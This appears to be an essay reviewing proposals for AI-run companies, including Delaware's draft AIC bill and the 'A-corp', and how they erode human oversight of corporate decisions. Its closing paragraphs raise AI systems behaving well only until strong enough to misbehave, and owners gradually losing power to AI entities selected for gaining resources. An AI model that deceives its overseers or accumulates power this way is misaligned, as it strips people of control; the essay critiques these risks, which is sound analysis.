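Fagan (2026) argues in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* that owners may eventually not need human oversight. Owners give managers discretion because they cannot write instructions for every event. For example, a manager told to buy fuel at a fixed price will miss a bargain, while one told to buy the cheapest fuel may choose an unreliable supplier. A manager's discretion is worth less once a machine can calculate the best choice.

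No company has eliminated managers' discretion yet, which Fagan attributes to changes that nobody can foresee. But he expects companies to move some routine operations into separate entities that follow detailed written instructions, and he thinks owners could delegate the remote monitoring of these entities too. In this account, human oversight can erode without a hostile bidder or a desperate board, once machines are good enough to replace it.

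Fagan assumes that full automation will become efficient in some areas but does not try to show when. Even where it is efficient, full automation isn't possible if the law requires a person, as in medicine. But companies could use the separate entities he describes to get around rules about boards. Northgate could keep nine human directors while a subsidiary's software signed every contract, much as Unilever got around the Ben & Jerry's board by transferring the Israeli business. To prevent this, a law would have to require a person to approve the contract itself, whichever company signed it.

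### Companies run by AI

Delaware may soon offer a legal form for such subsidiaries. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026), in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, describe an "artificial intelligence company" whose daily affairs an AI agent would manage. It could own property, sign contracts and go to court. Its single owner would have to give it enough capital, and beyond that would be liable for its debts only in cases of fraud or deliberate lawbreaking. Nay argued in 2023 that several states' laws did not clearly prevent AI from running a company with no human in charge, so the plan may partly regulate something already possible.

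The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), a draft bill dated 2 June, would at first allow these companies only in a 30-month trial. A committee with ten voting members, including the attorney general and the chief justice, would normally decide on each application within 30 days. It could exempt an applicant from state rules if the responsible agency agreed. Applicants would have to be Delaware entities, not individuals, and swear that they could shut down their AI agent. A company like Northgate could therefore apply. Spotlight Delaware reports that legislators will not consider the bill until 2027.

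People would decide which of these companies could exist and would have the power to shut them down, but nobody would have to approve their contracts. This kind of oversight is closer to an audit than to approval. The trial might at least produce evidence on whether audits work, since each company would have to keep a log of its activities.

Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez argue that unless the law offers AI-run businesses a new kind of company, they will move offshore, out of reach of any court. This argument is weak because any state could use it to justify loosening its rules by pointing to a place with looser ones. Anthropic's similar argument for dropping its promise to pause has the same weakness. Petrin's view that someone can usually be held responsible under existing law also weakens the case for a new kind of company. The liability shield could leave victims worse off. If an adequately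 capitalised AI company with $1 million caused $5 million of harm, its owner would lose $1 million and the victims could have to bear the remaining $4 million in losses.

Critics also question who is behind the plan. The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* points out that the plan's two authors are Patibanda-Sanchez, the Delaware Secretary of State, who would run the trial, and Nay, the founder of Norm Ai, which is building it and leads the private side of the project. Delaware also has money at stake, since taxes and fees from companies registered there bring in more than $2 billion a year, about a third of the state's revenue. Patibanda-Sanchez told a meeting in June that a new type of company would be a "huge benefit to our state's revenues". Competition between states can therefore push lawmakers towards delegation, much as competition between companies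 pushes boards.

The limits of the plan are still unclear. Spotlight Delaware asked its main drafter, John Mark Zeberkiewicz, whether an AI company could run a small nuclear power plant. He conceded that it could but doubted that anyone would try. The D&O Diary's *Brave New World* adds that such companies would pose an entirely new challenge for the insurers that cover directors and officers against lawsuits.

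Arbel and colleagues propose a similar entity, the "A-corp", to solve a different problem. AI agents can copy themselves, merge and vanish, so a court may not be able to tell which agent caused a harm. People would own each A-corp and AI systems would run it. Every action it took would need a secure digital certificate, which would let a court trace the action to the owners. The AI systems would also need the A-corp's money and computing power to pursue their goals, so the threat of damages should deter them from breaking the law.

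Arbel and colleagues expect competition to help, because badly governed A-corps would waste their resources and fail. They also respond to the objections that AI systems might behave well only until they were strong enough to misbehave, and that people might gradually lose power to them. Competition seems unlikely to prevent this gradual loss of power. Alchian's reasoning implies that the surviving A-corps would be those best at gaining and keeping resources, whether or not their human owners understood what the A-corps were doing.
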